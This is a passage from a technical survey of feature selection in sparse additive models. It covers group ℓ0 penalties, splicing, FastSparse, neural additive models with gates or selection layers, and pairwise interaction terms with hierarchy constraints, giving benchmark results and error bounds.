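| Group SCAD | 9.5 | 59.1 | 24.5 | 19.9 | 57.8 | 1.56 |

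In the first setting, the ℓ0 method selected 1.1 false groups on average, compared with 199 for the group lasso, but it missed slightly more true groups. Its prediction error was not clearly different from group MCP's, since both averages have standard errors of more than 1.

Part of the gap in false groups comes from tuning. The researchers set every penalty by prediction error on validation data, which favours dense group lasso models, and they used neither refitting nor adaptive weights to correct for this. When they instead chose the MCP penalty with a criterion that favours small models, MCP selected 10.1 false groups but found only 6.0 of the ten true ones, and its error rose to 48.8.

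Those simulations used groups of ordinary linear features. Hazimeh and colleagues tested additive models on the Boston house prices data. To the 13 original features they added 50 noise features, made by shuffling the values of five real features ten times each. They used 406 houses for training and 50 for validation, and fitted a smooth curve to each feature. The ℓ0 model had its lowest test error with seven features. The group lasso's lowest error was higher and required about 60 features, at least 47 of which must have been noise.

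This result comes from one random split, with about 50 houses left for testing, and the group lasso used for comparison had no refit. A group lasso penalty doesn't always keep so much noise, as SpAM's result on the same houses showed.

In a third comparison, the researchers used 3,482 words, grouped into 100 topics, to predict how helpful readers found 5,868 Amazon food reviews. The ℓ0 method needed five topics to reach its lowest test error, while the group lasso and group SCAD needed about 60 to reach roughly the same error.

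### Error bounds

Hazimeh and colleagues also prove limits on the prediction error. Let q be the number of candidate groups, k the number that truly matter, T the number of coefficients per group, n the number of cases and σ² the variance of the noise. For a linear model with groups, the best subset of size k satisfies

average squared prediction error ≤ C σ² · k [T + log(q/k)] / n

with probability at least 1 − (k/q)^k. The error here is the distance from the true average outcome, measured at the training cases. C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The T term covers the estimation of k·T coefficients, and the logarithm is the price of having to search for the right groups.

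The group lasso has a similar bound with log q in place of log(q/k). For the first simulation setting, with q = 10,000, k = 10 and T = 10, the bracketed term is 16.9 for ℓ0 and 19.2 for the group lasso, a difference of 12%. The bounds differ more in their assumptions, since the group lasso bound requires that the important groups not overlap too much with the others, whereas the ℓ0 bound holds however strongly the features are correlated. When no such condition holds, the error of the ordinary lasso falls no faster than 1/√n on some known datasets.

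For additive models with a penalty on the second derivative, the bound becomes

average squared prediction error ≤ C σ² · k [ k^(1/5) · n^(−4/5) + log(e·q/k) / n ]

Estimating a whole curve takes more data than estimating a fixed number of coefficients, so the first term falls as n^(−4/5) rather than 1/n. The effect of q is mild. With 1,000 cases and seven relevant features, going from 63 candidates to 6,300 raises the bracket from 0.0091 to 0.0137, an increase of about 50%.

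Both bounds assume independent, normally distributed noise, a true model of the assumed form and a solver that has found the best subset. They apply when the number of features is limited directly, not through a λ0 penalty. For additive models, they use the square root of the roughness integral and require a smoothness setting above a minimum that depends on the noise. The simplified formula above also assumes that the total roughness of the true curves is about σk. When many features overlap only moderately, the group lasso achieves a comparable rate, so ℓ0 has a theoretical advantage mainly when overlap is strong.

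The result for the linear case also covers a solver that stops early. If the remaining gap is τ, the bound grows by at most a constant times σ²τ. In the first simulation setting, the bound without its constant factor is 0.17σ², so a gap of 1% would make little difference. These results all guarantee that the predictions are close, but not that the selected features are the true ones.

### Splicing

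Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *A Splicing Approach to Best Subset of Groups Selection*, do prove that their method finds the true groups, though under stricter conditions. Splicing, available in the R package abess, fixes the number of groups k and exchanges several at a time. It first rescales each group so that its columns are uncorrelated and have equal size. Then it proceeds as follows:

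1. Start with the k groups most strongly related to the outcome, and fit them by least squares.
2. For each selected group, compute ½‖β_j‖², the amount by which the loss would rise if the group were zero and the others stayed fixed.
3. For each group outside the model, compute ½‖d_j‖², where d_j is the average product of its columns with the residuals. This is the amount by which the loss would fall if the group came in.
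4. Exchange the selected groups with the smallest values for the outside groups with the largest, and refit the whole model.
5. Keep the exchange if the loss falls by more than a small threshold. Otherwise try exchanging fewer groups, and stop when no exchange passes.

Swap search may test every possible exchange, but splicing tests only the most promising ones. Two groups per exchange gave the shortest running times in the researchers' tests. To choose k, they run the algorithm for a range of sizes and minimize

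n · log(loss) + (number of coefficients) · log(number of candidate groups) · log(log n)

As the sample grows, the probability that this procedure selects exactly the true groups approaches one, and its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. The theorem covers only favourable data, so it doesn't contradict the NP-hardness of subset selection. Every relevant group must have a strong enough effect, and the groups must not overlap too much. One sufficient condition is that for any 2k groups, the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix lie between 0.812 and 1.188. Two single features with correlation r have eigenvalues 1 − r and 1 + r, so even one pair with a correlation above 0.188 violates the condition.

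In practice, splicing can tolerate more than that. One simulation had 1,000 cases and 2,000 groups of five features, with a correlation of 0.45 between features in neighbouring groups. Splicing found 99% of the ten true groups and almost no false ones, and going through all the model sizes took about 1.5 seconds on a laptop.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted curves to gene activity in 120 rats. They wanted to predict the activity of TRIM32, a gene linked to a hereditary eye disease, from 2,000 other measurements, each with a spline of five coefficients. Over 100 random splits into 100 training and 20 test animals, they recorded these averages:

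| Method | Curves selected | Test error × 100 | Standard deviation of the test error × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splicing | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Greedy selection of groups | 1.01 | 1.16 | 2.29 |
| Group lasso, tuned by BIC | 32.01 | 1.03 | 1.38 |
| Group lasso, tuned by cross-validation | 33.35 | 1.19 | 1.99 |
| Group MCP, tuned by BIC | 1.21 | 1.14 | 0.85 |

A model with one curve predicted about as well as one with 32, but the errors varied far more between splits than between methods. The researchers also chose the 2,000 measurements for their association with TRIM32 before splitting the data, so all the errors are probably too low. When they repeated the selection on 100 resamples, splicing chose one measurement 62% of the time and the runner-up 27%, a variation that the final plot does not show.

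### Counting steps instead of curves

Other work uses ℓ0 to count the steps in binned curves, which is how Zhong and colleagues measure sparsity. *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced FastSparse, which replaces each continuous feature with yes-or-no indicators such as "age is at least 50" and "age is at least 51". A feature's curve is the weighted sum of its indicators, so each nonzero coefficient creates one step and adds λ0 to the penalty.

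Adding a sixth step to a model's age curve might reduce the loss by 3, while adding a first step for blood pressure reduces it by 3.1. The blood pressure step then gives the lower FastSparse objective, because either step increases the penalty by λ0. Under a group penalty, changing the age curve doesn't increase the penalty once age is in the model, while adding blood pressure increases it by λ0.

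On a dataset of 10,459 loan applicants from the credit-scoring company FICO, FastSparse reduced 1,917 indicators to 19 in under five seconds. The model's AUC was close to 0.8, about the same as the best black-box models. The model uses at most 19 features, since several indicators can belong to the same feature.

The speed comes largely from rejecting bad swaps without fitting them. FastSparse usually includes a small ridge penalty of strength λ2, which forces the loss to curve upward by at least a known amount. If the loss is F before a new indicator enters and its slope with respect to the new coefficient is a, then no value of that coefficient can bring the loss below

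F − a² / (4λ2)

Suppose the current model has a loss of 100, removing one indicator raises the loss to 103, and a possible replacement has a slope of 0.1. With λ2 = 0.001, the replacement can bring the loss down to 100.5 at best, so the algorithm rejects it immediately. In each round, FastSparse first tries to replace the selected indicators with the fewest past failed replacement attempts. Liu and colleagues report that their methods were generally two to five times as fast as earlier ones with similar accuracy. Like other swap searches, FastSparse gives no certificate of optimality, but its result can be the starting model for a solver that does.

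### Weak signals

Leaving selected curves at full height is an advantage when the effects are strong. When they are weak, an estimate at full height contains a lot of noise, and shrinking it improves predictions. Suppose a feature has a true coefficient β, and the data give an estimate with an error variance of s². Multiplying the estimate by c changes the expected squared error from s² to

c² s² + (1 − c)² β²

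The best c is β² / (β² + s²). The error falls by only 10% when β is three times s (c = 0.9), but by half when β equals s (c = 0.5). Thompson and Vahid make this case for combining the two penalties, with λ0 to choose the groups and λg to shrink them. They point to simulations, including those of Hastie and colleagues, in which shrinkage methods perform better under noise than best subset selection.

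Hazimeh and colleagues add a ridge penalty for the same reason. In their main simulations, the true signal had ten times the variance of the noise, so a perfect model would explain 91% of the variance in the outcome. Many medical and social outcomes are much less predictable, and for these an ℓ0 penalty with no shrinkage is more likely to have higher test error than the group lasso. In the Amazon reviews, words on the same topic were also strongly correlated, and the five-topic model relied on a ridge penalty to handle this. An analyst can tune λ0 and the ridge strength together on validation data, which means fitting a grid of models instead of a single path.

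## Feature selection inside neural additive models

The group lasso and the group ℓ0 penalty both have an update rule that sets a whole group of coefficients to zero. Neural networks usually train without such a rule. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so a weight is much more likely to end up near zero than exactly at zero. A NAM trained this way keeps a curve for every feature, even if many of the curves are almost flat.

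Researchers have selected features in neural additive models by penalizing each feature's network as a group, by fixing the number of curves in advance, and by running a separate selection step before the final fit.

### Why small steps miss zero

Suppose a feature has a single weight w that does nothing to improve predictions, and the lasso penalty on it is λg|w|. The slope of the penalty is λg for any positive w, however small, so with a learning rate of η each step subtracts ηλg from w. If ηλg is 0.1 and the weight starts at 0.25, it goes to 0.15, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05 and so on. A lower learning rate makes the jumps smaller but doesn't stop them. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (Kolb, Frost and colleagues, 2025) plots the same behaviour for a group of two weights, which circle zero without settling there.

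A proximal method fixes this by taking a gradient step on the loss alone and then applying the group lasso's shortening rule from earlier, with a cut-off of ηλg. In the example, the weight drops from 0.05 straight to zero and stays there. But Kolb and colleagues say such methods are complicated to add to ordinary training software and need their own tuning.

### Penalizing each network as a group

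Xu, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Neural Additive Model*, applied the group lasso to NAMs. Their model, SNAM, minimizes

Loss + λg Σ ‖Θ_j‖

where Θ_j is the list of all the weights in feature j's network. If every weight in the list is zero, so is the curve.

The penalty works less predictably here than it does for splines. The norm of a spline's coefficients is closely related to the height of its curve, but a network multiplies its layers together. In a network with three layers of weights and no biases, halving every weight reduces the curve to an eighth of its height. Removal is also permanent, whereas in SpAM a curve that has shrunk to zero can return in a later cycle. When all of a network's weights are zero, changing any one of them leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is zero and training cannot bring the feature back.

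Xu and colleagues prove that SNAM can select exactly the right features, but only for a simplified version in which the hidden layers keep their random starting weights and only the output layer trains. Each curve is then a weighted sum of fixed functions, and the problem becomes an ordinary group lasso. Their proof, like the one for SpAM, assumes that the relevant features can't predict an irrelevant one too well.

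In their experiments, they trained all the layers. One simulation had 3,000 cases and 24 features, of which four mattered. SNAM kept exactly those four, with a mean squared error of 10.6, compared with 25.8 for SpAM and 139.7 for the lasso. The noise had a variance of only 1, so even SNAM was far from the best possible model. The results on real data were mixed:

| Data | Features | Features SNAM kept | NAM | SNAM |
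|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 8 | 7 | Squared error 0.451 | Squared error 0.567 |
| Criminal defendants (COMPAS) | 13 | 5 | AUC 0.714 | AUC 0.745 |
| Superconductors | 131 | 72 | Squared error 274.1 | Squared error 280.3 |

On the house price data, SNAM removed one feature and the error rose by 26%. Flattening the seven remaining curves may have caused some of that increase. On the COMPAS data, the lasso reached an AUC of 0.743 with 12 features, so SNAM's gain there was mainly that it used fewer features.

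Xu and colleagues describe a proximal method, but by default they trained with Adam, a form of gradient descent. The networks they count as removed may therefore have had very small weights instead of zeros.

### Gates that make a smooth penalty sparse

D-Gating gets around the problem without a special training method. It writes a group of weights w as a product, w = a·u, where u is a list as long as w and a is a single number, the gate. Ordinary gradient descent then trains a and u with a ridge penalty on both:

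(λg/2) (‖u‖² + a²)

This penalty is smooth everywhere. But the length of w is |a|·‖u‖, so the same expression equals

λg‖w‖ + (λg/2) (‖u‖ − |a|)²

The first part is the group lasso penalty. The second part is zero when the gate and the list have the same size, and training can always reduce it without changing w. For example, if w has length 4, a gate of 1 requires a list of length 4, and half the sum of squares is 8.5. With a gate of 2 and a list of length 2, half the sum of squares is 4, which equals the length of w. Kolb and colleagues prove that the gated problem and the group lasso problem have the same local minima.

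The weights no longer jump back and forth across zero, because the pull of a ridge penalty weakens as a weight shrinks. Near zero, the loss makes a and u grow at rate G, the steepness of the loss at w = 0, while the penalty makes them shrink at rate λg. If G is less than λg, both shrink by a constant factor each step. With a factor of 0.99, w shrinks by about 2% per step, and after 1,000 steps it is about two billionths of its original length. It still isn't exactly zero, but any sensible cut-off will remove it.

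More gates give a different penalty. With D factors in total, meaning the list and D − 1 gates, the penalty becomes λg‖w‖^(2/D). For λg = 1 it compares with a fixed charge as follows:

| Length of w | One gate | Three gates | Fixed charge for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

Three gates give a penalty between the group lasso and the group ℓ0 penalty, which shrinks tall curves less than the group lasso does. This matters because over-shrinkage leads the group lasso to keep unimportant features in neural networks too, as *Sparse-Input Neural Network Using Group Concave Regularization* points out. However, the penalty is no longer convex. Kolb and colleagues recommend two or three gates.

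D-SNAM adds the gates to a neural additive model (NAM) by placing them on the first layer of each feature's network. A simulation compared it with SNAM on 1,000 cases with 20 independent features, five of which were relevant. Both methods were run over a range of penalties with five-fold cross-validation, and a network counted as removed if the norm of its weights was below 0.001. SNAM did not shrink the weights enough to remove networks, so it would have needed a separate pruning step. D-SNAM removed the irrelevant features and kept the relevant ones. With two or three gates, the D-SNAM models with the lowest cross-validated error were much sparser than with one gate, and their error was clearly lower than SNAM's.

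The comparison partly reflects training methods, since Kolb and colleagues trained SNAM by direct gradient descent, and a proximal method would have given it exact zeros. The features were also independent of one another, so the comparison did not test the harder case of a feature that stands in for two others, like x3 in the earlier example.

### Fixing the number of curves

A penalty controls the number of features only indirectly. Kishimoto and colleagues instead create k networks at the start, fewer than the number of features, and let each network find its own input during training. Kishimoto and colleagues presented this method at a conference in 2024 and posted the paper on arXiv in 2026, so its comparisons are with models from 2024 or earlier. The model, NAM-FS, is

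b + Σ f_i(v_i · x), with v_i = entmax(π_i / τ)

where the sum runs over the k curves. Each curve has a list π_i with one adjustable score per feature. Entmax turns the scores into weights that are never negative and add up to 1, so at first the input to a curve is a weighted average of features. In the variant that Kishimoto and colleagues use, the weight of feature j is

v_ij = max(π_ij / (2τ) − θ_i, 0)²

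where θ_i is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. Unlike softmax, the more common function for this purpose, entmax can give a weight of exactly zero. Lowering the temperature τ moves the weight toward the feature with the highest score. For three features with fixed scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, the weights are:

| Temperature | Score 1.0 | Score 0.8 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
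| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Kishimoto and colleagues lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 over the first 4,000 training steps. They then give each curve the feature with the highest score and continue training with those inputs fixed.

In Kishimoto and colleagues' network design, a plain NAM has 6,721 parameters for each of its p features, while NAM-FS with k curves has k(p + 6,721) parameters. With 5,000 features, the NAM has 33.6 million parameters, and NAM-FS has 5.9 million with 500 curves or 0.6 million with 50. With 561 features and 500 curves, NAM-FS has only 3% fewer parameters than the NAM. Kishimoto and colleagues also add the selection layer to the neural basis model (NBM), in which one shared network produces 100 basis functions and each curve is a weighted sum of them. Both versions can also select pairs of features, which the section on interactions covers.

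They used six classification datasets with 561 to 5,000 features, including smartphone sensor readings (HAR), recordings of spoken letters (ISOLET) and small images of clothing (F-MNIST). As a simpler alternative, they ranked the features by mutual information, kept the top 50 or 500 and trained an ordinary NAM on those. The table gives average test accuracy over ten runs, in per cent.

| Dataset | Features | NAM, all features | NAM-FS, 50 curves | Filter, 50 features | NAM-FS, 500 curves | Filter, 500 features |
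|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 561 | 98.5 | 97.6 | 92.8 | 98.8 | 98.1 |
| ISOLET | 617 | 95.3 | 92.6 | 74.7 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
| F-MNIST | 784 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 56.7 | 86.0 | 86.1 |
| Epsilon | 2,000 | 89.5 | 84.4 | 80.1 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| guillermo | 4,296 | 77.1 | 75.5 | 76.8 | 78.0 | 72.6 |
| Gisette | 5,000 | 97.2 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 96.8 | 97.1 |

With 50 curves, NAM-FS beat the filter on five of the six datasets, by as much as 25 points on the clothing images. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so the 50 highest-scoring pixels include many near-copies. With 500 curves, each method beat the other on three datasets. In the three smallest datasets, 500 is most of the features, so there is little to select.

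These settings help with computation more than with reading, since nobody can study 500 plots and even 50 is a lot. Kishimoto and colleagues suggest using as many curves as the hardware allows when accuracy is the goal, and they report that the method's advantages fade when there are fewer than 100 features. They did not test models with 10 or 20 curves, which would help readers most. Logistic regression, which gives each feature a straight line, was also more accurate than every additive network on Epsilon (89.9%) and Gisette (97.9%), so there is little reason to use curves on some of these datasets.

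Two curves can select the same feature, because each has its own scores and nothing in the formula discourages duplicates. The model remains readable, because a reader can plot the sum of two curves for age, but it uses fewer than k features. If 500 curves each selected one of 561 features at random, they would cover only about 331 of them. Selection during training isn't random, but Kishimoto and colleagues don't report how many different features their models used.

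### A softmax version with an error bound

In *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees*, Ledent and Liu (2025) found signs of this overlap in a similar model, SparXnet. In a simulation with five relevant and five irrelevant features, SparXnet with eight curves selected fewer of the relevant features than the lasso did. They attribute this to several curves choosing the same input.

SparXnet uses softmax, so its weights approach zero without reaching it. In one simulation with one relevant feature and two irrelevant ones, the relevant feature received a weight of 0.9999995. But Ledent and Liu acknowledge that the weights don't always become this concentrated. A curve may then depend on a mixture of features, so its plot no longer shows the effect of any one of them.

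Their main theoretical result is a bound on how much worse the model that fits the training data best can be than the best possible SparXnet model. To keep this gap below ε, the number of cases needed grows roughly as

k L² / ε²

where k is the number of curves and L is the steepest slope that any curve may have. The number of candidate features enters only through a logarithm, as it does in the bounds for group ℓ0, and the size of the networks doesn't matter. So twice as many curves need about twice as much data, while searching among many more features costs little.

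The bound is too loose for planning a study. With 10,000 cases, 40 features, six curves and all the other quantities set to 1, it limits the gap to about 530, even though the loss can't exceed 1. It also assumes that training finds the best fit and, like the group ℓ0 bounds, covers only prediction error.

SparXnet's AUC ranked second or third among six methods on five of six real datasets, and fourth on the heart disease dataset. These AUCs are probably too high, because Ledent and Liu averaged only the five of 30 runs that did best on validation data, and they tuned the random split between training and test data along with other settings. A six-curve credit model that they plot in detail reached an AUC of 0.82, while the average in their comparison for that dataset is 0.91.

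### Selecting first and refitting

Another approach uses one fit to choose the features and a second to draw the curves. *GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) does this by training a network for every feature and then pruning the least important. Van Ness and Udell point out that this method fully trains many curves that it later deletes.

Their package, dnamite, multiplies each curve by a gate that training can close along the way. The gate is a smooth-step function of an adjustable number μ:

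s(μ) = 0 if μ ≤ −c/2
s(μ) = ½ + 3μ/(2c) − 2μ³/c³ if μ is between −c/2 and c/2
s(μ) = 1 if μ ≥ c/2

The setting c controls how quickly gates open and close. With c = 1, a gate is 0.5 at μ = 0, about 0.03 at μ = −0.4, and exactly zero at μ = −0.5 and below. By contrast, a sigmoid, the usual S-shaped function in neural networks, only approaches zero. Below −c/2 the gate is flat, so the loss has no slope with respect to μ and training cannot reopen it. The software can therefore drop the feature immediately.

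The penalty is λ0 Σ s(μ_j). Once every gate is 0 or 1, this equals λ0 times the number of selected features, which is the group ℓ0 penalty. While some gates are still between 0 and 1, the sum is a smooth approximation of that number.

The earlier paper *Interpretable Prediction and Feature Selection for Survival Analysis* (Van Ness and Udell, 2024) uses the same gates in a model that predicts the time until an event such as death. It adds a second penalty that pushes half-open gates toward 0 or 1. To get a chosen number of features, the method searches for λ0 by bisection. It fits the model, raises λ0 if there are too many features or lowers it if there are too few, and narrows the range each time. Each trial requires fitting the model again, and there may be no λ0 that gives the desired number, as in the earlier example with losses of 100, 90 and 60.

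To demonstrate dnamite, Van Ness and Udell predicted deaths in hospital from the records of 36,639 patients. The package selected 12 of 757 features, plus one feature pair, and the refitted model had an AUC of 0.879. A second model used 20 features chosen by hand (17 clinical measurements from an established benchmark, plus age, gender and ethnicity). It also included five feature pairs and had an AUC of 0.852.

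This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of automatic selection, because the two models started from different information. The 757 features include nurses' observations, such as whether the patient was oriented, that the benchmark set lacks. Orientation was the most important feature, and Van Ness and Udell note that some users may want to exclude it because it could reveal the outcome. The result also comes from a single random seed, and there is no model using all 757 features against which to measure how much selection reduced accuracy.

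*IGANN Sparse* (2024) makes the selection step simpler by using networks whose hidden layers keep their random starting weights, as in the simplified SNAM. Each feature then supplies a fixed block of numbers, and choosing features becomes a best-subset problem over blocks. The method picks the subset that minimizes the Bayesian information criterion, which the paper writes as

BIC = (number of selected features) · ln(n) − 2 ln(likelihood)

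where n is the number of cases. The charge is for each feature, although a block has several coefficients, and this makes the criterion lenient. With 20,640 cases the charge is 9.9. If a block has ten coefficients, an irrelevant feature will lower the second term by about 10 on average through chance alone.

That may be one reason why the models were often not very sparse. Across 14 datasets, with 20 repetitions of five-fold cross-validation, *IGANN Sparse* kept between 4% and 90% of the features. The best case was a crime dataset, where it kept about four of 100 features and the error rose only from 0.771 to 0.778. On an income dataset, it kept about half the features, but the AUC fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The paper counts a sparse model as better than the full one if it comes within one standard deviation of the full model's performance. By this generous standard, the sparse model was significantly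 better on 11 datasets. As a feature selector, it beat the lasso on nine datasets and lost on five.

### Exact zeros, model size and repeated runs

| Method | Are removed features exactly zero? | How to set the number of features | What repeated runs measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAM | Only with a proximal method | Tune λg | No repeated selection |
| D-SNAM | Nearly; needs a small cut-off | Tune λg | Error and sparsity over five folds |
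| NAM-FS | Yes, once the inputs are fixed | Directly, apart from duplicates | Accuracy over ten seeds |
| SparXnet | Nearly, if the weights concentrate | Directly, apart from duplicates and mixtures | AUC of the best five of 30 runs; recovery of known features in simulations |
| dnamite | Yes | Tune λ0, by bisection if needed | One seed |
| *IGANN Sparse* | Yes | BIC chooses it | Error and share of features kept over 100 fits |

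An analyst who needs at most eight curves can get them most directly from NAM-FS or SparXnet, although neither has a strong record with so few curves on real data. Reaching that number with dnamite takes several fits, but its gates close completely and no two curves share a feature.

As the last column shows, none of these studies reports how often two runs with different seeds select the same features on real data. This is the largest gap in the evidence. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the selections match, because different subsets can predict equally well. There is reason to expect some variation, since the networks start from random weights and several of the methods can't restore a feature after removing it. When features overlap, like the two laboratory tests in the earlier example, the one whose network happens to learn faster may capture the shared effect, and the method may then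 remove the other.

An analyst can check how stable the selection is by counting how often each feature is selected across resamples, as Meier and colleagues did for their DNA patterns, and changing the seed each time as well. The error bands that dnamite draws around its curves leave out uncertainty about which features belong in the model, because the package selects the features only once and the bands come from five models fitted to different splits of the data.

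## Interactions between features and the number of plots

A model with 40 features has 40 curves, but the features also form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, and each pair can have its own term. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs. A pair term f_jk(x_j, x_k) depends on both features, so its plot is a heat map, with one feature along each side and colour showing the contribution. If each curve has 10 coefficients and each heat map has a 5 × 5 grid of them, a 40-feature model with every pair included needs 400 coefficients for its curves and 19,500 for its heat maps.

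### When a model needs a pair

A model without pair terms assumes that changing one feature has the same effect whatever the values of the others. *A Lasso for Hierarchical Interactions* (Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani, 2013) gives the example of two symptoms that each point weakly to a disease but together make a doctor confident. Suppose either symptom alone raises the log-odds by 0.5 and both together raise it by 3. The two symptoms' separate curves add up to only 1, so the model needs a pair term to add the remaining 2.

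How much pairs help depends on the data. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (Enouen and Liu, 2022) compares neural additive models with and without pairs. On bicycle rentals, adding pairs cut the squared error from 0.387 to 0.127, largely because of one pair, the hour and whether it was a working day. Rentals peak at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days but stay high all afternoon on days off, and no single curve for the hour fits both patterns. On household energy use, adding pairs raised the error from 0.718 to 0.763.

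A missing pair does not always cause a large error, because curves can imitate it. Enouen and Liu point out that if x1 and x2 are always equal, then x1·x2 is the same as x1², which is a curve. Weaker correlation allows partial imitation. If the two features are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation r, the best two curves explain this share of the variance of x1·x2:

(2r / (1 + r²))²

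The share is zero at r = 0, 64% at r = 0.5 and 99% at r = 0.9. Both curves are U-shaped, although the true effect of each feature is a straight line whose slope depends on the value of the other feature.

Leaving out heat maps can increase the number of curves, because curves for other features can replace a missing pair. For example, if doctors give a drug only to patients with both of two symptoms, a curve for the drug can replace the heat map for those symptoms. Ibrahim, Mazumder and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Census Survey Response Rates with Parsimonious Additive Models and Structured Interactions*, suspect that something similar happened in their census data, where the model without pairs used 184 features and the models with pairs used 154 or fewer.

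### Weak and strong hierarchy

One way to limit the pairs is to allow a pair only when the model also includes curves for its features. Weak hierarchy requires a curve for at least one of the two features, and strong hierarchy requires curves for both. An EBM satisfies strong hierarchy because it keeps every curve. The pruned ALS model described earlier violates strong hierarchy because time appears in all ten pairs but has no curve of its own.

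Bien and colleagues give several arguments for hierarchy. One is that features with large main effects are more likely to have sizeable interactions, so the rule directs the search to the most promising pairs. Another is that without hierarchy, a linear model depends on where a scale's zero lies. A term x1·x2 without a term for x1 implies that x1 has no effect exactly when x2 is zero. Adding a constant b to x2 turns x1·x2 into x1·x2 + b·x1, so changing the temperature scale, for example, would create a main effect. This argument is weaker for curves and heat maps, where a flat curve means that the feature's effect averages out over the data. That doesn't depend on the units, although it may not hold in another population.

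The most practical argument is that someone has to measure the features. Suppose that heat maps contain only what curves cannot express, and that these two models predict equally well:

| Model | Terms | Features to measure | Terms after adding the curves that strong hierarchy requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_12 + f_34 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| f_1 + f_2 + f_12 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

A penalty on the number of terms favours the model with four features and two heat maps, but a clinic that pays for each laboratory test would prefer the model with two features. Strong hierarchy resolves the conflict between these two models because it requires a curve for every feature in a heat map. The four-feature model would have to add four curves, so the penalty would also favour the two-feature model.

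Models with the same number of terms can use very different numbers of features. Four features produce ten terms if the model includes all their curves and pairs, but ten pairs with no curves can involve 20 different features. In a small example with real data, Bien and colleagues classified olive oils by region from eight fatty acids. At five terms, their hierarchical lasso used four of the acids on average, and a lasso without the hierarchy rule used six.

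### A charge for each pair

Ibrahim and colleagues extend the group ℓ0 penalty to pairs. Their estimator ELAAN-I minimizes

average squared error + λs · (roughness of all curves and surfaces) + λ0 · (number of curves + α · number of pairs)

where α is at least 1. With λ0 = 2 and α = 1.5, a curve has to lower the rest of the objective by more than 2 to enter, and a pair by more than 3. The algorithm treats each surface as one more group and applies the keep-or-drop update described earlier to curves and surfaces in turn.

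This objective allows a heat map to include the individual curves of its two features. A single surface for x1 and x2 can represent f_1 + f_2 + f_12 with a penalty of αλ0, whereas three separate terms have a total penalty of (2 + α)λ0. The model with the single surface has fewer plots, but the reader has to find the effect of each feature inside a heat map.

ELAAN-H adds strong hierarchy. It gives each curve the 0-or-1 switch w_j described earlier and each pair a similar switch w_jk, and requires

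w_jk ≤ w_j and w_jk ≤ w_k

If a pair's switch is 1, both curve switches must be 1 as well. Weak hierarchy would need only w_jk ≤ w_j + w_k.

Updating one group at a time no longer works, because removing a curve would also force out its pairs. Ibrahim and colleagues instead find an approximate solution:

1. Run ELAAN-I over a grid of λ0 and λs, and collect every curve and pair that appears in any of the models. Add the curves that these pairs require.
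2. Let the switches take any value between 0 and 1, and solve this easier problem.
3. Set every switch above a cut-off to 1 and the others to 0. A pair's switch never exceeds those of its two curves, so any cut-off that keeps the pair keeps the curves.
4. Refit the remaining terms without the counting penalty.

The constraint trades terms for features. On the census data, ELAAN-H used 388 terms from 133 features, and ELAAN-I used 234 terms from 154.

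Fitting pairs also takes more data than fitting curves. For ELAAN-I with α = 1, Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the squared prediction error can fall as n^(−2/3), compared with n^(−4/5) for curves alone. With n = 1,000 cases, these factors are 0.010 and 0.004. The proof assumes an exact minimum, which the algorithm does not guarantee.

### Recovering seven known terms

Ibrahim and colleagues tested both estimators on simulated data with ten features. The true model had a curve for each of x1 to x4 and interactions for three pairs, (x1, x2), (x1, x3) and (x3, x4), so it satisfied strong hierarchy. They repeated each simulation setting 100 times and tuned each method by cross-validation. The error below is the average squared distance from the true function. The F1 score, defined earlier, here measures how well the selected terms match the true ones.

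| Method | Error, 100 cases | 200 cases | 400 cases | F1 for curves, 100 cases | 400 cases | F1 for pairs, 100 cases | 400 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.274 | 0.170 | 0.100 | 57 | 57 | 51 | 83 |
| GAMI-Net | 0.281 | 0.114 | 0.063 | 62 | 58 | 22 | 39 |
| ELAAN-I | 0.220 | 0.077 | 0.035 | 85 | 97 | 40 | 87 |
| ELAAN-H | 0.180 | 0.081 | 0.038 | 93 | 99 | 67 | 90 |

The EBM scored 57 for curves because it kept all ten when only four are true. GAMI-Net has a pruning step, but if it kept the four true curves, its scores of 62 and 58 imply that it kept nine or ten curves on average. COSSO, the spline method from 2006, had lower errors than both, at 0.094 with 200 cases and 0.043 with 400, although those figures come from an earlier paper.

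ELAAN-H had clearly lower error only with 100 cases, and the true model suited its constraint. The next table shows the percentage of times each estimator found the true pairs.

| True pair | ELAAN-I, 100 cases | 200 cases | 400 cases | ELAAN-H, 100 cases | 200 cases | 400 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 69 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| x1 and x3 | 18 | 74 | 97 | 100 | 94 | 99 |
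| x3 and x4 | 0 | 14 | 42 | 96 | 33 | 59 |

Oddly, ELAAN-H found the last pair in 96% of runs with 100 cases but in only 33% with 200. With 100 cases, it probably kept nearly every pair among the four relevant features. This would explain its F1 score of 67, which is also the score of a model that includes all six possible pairs of these features when only three are true.

ELAAN-I also missed the curve for x1 in 10% of runs, even with 1,000 cases. The true curve is a straight line and x1 belongs to two of the pairs, so a heat map for one of those pairs probably included x1's effect.

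### Finding pairs in stages

Neural methods usually avoid a joint search over all curves and pairs. The selection layers described in the previous section can choose pairs as well as single features. Other methods narrow down the candidates in stages. *GAMI-Net* starts with the curves:

1. Train a network for each feature and rank the curves by their variance over the training data.
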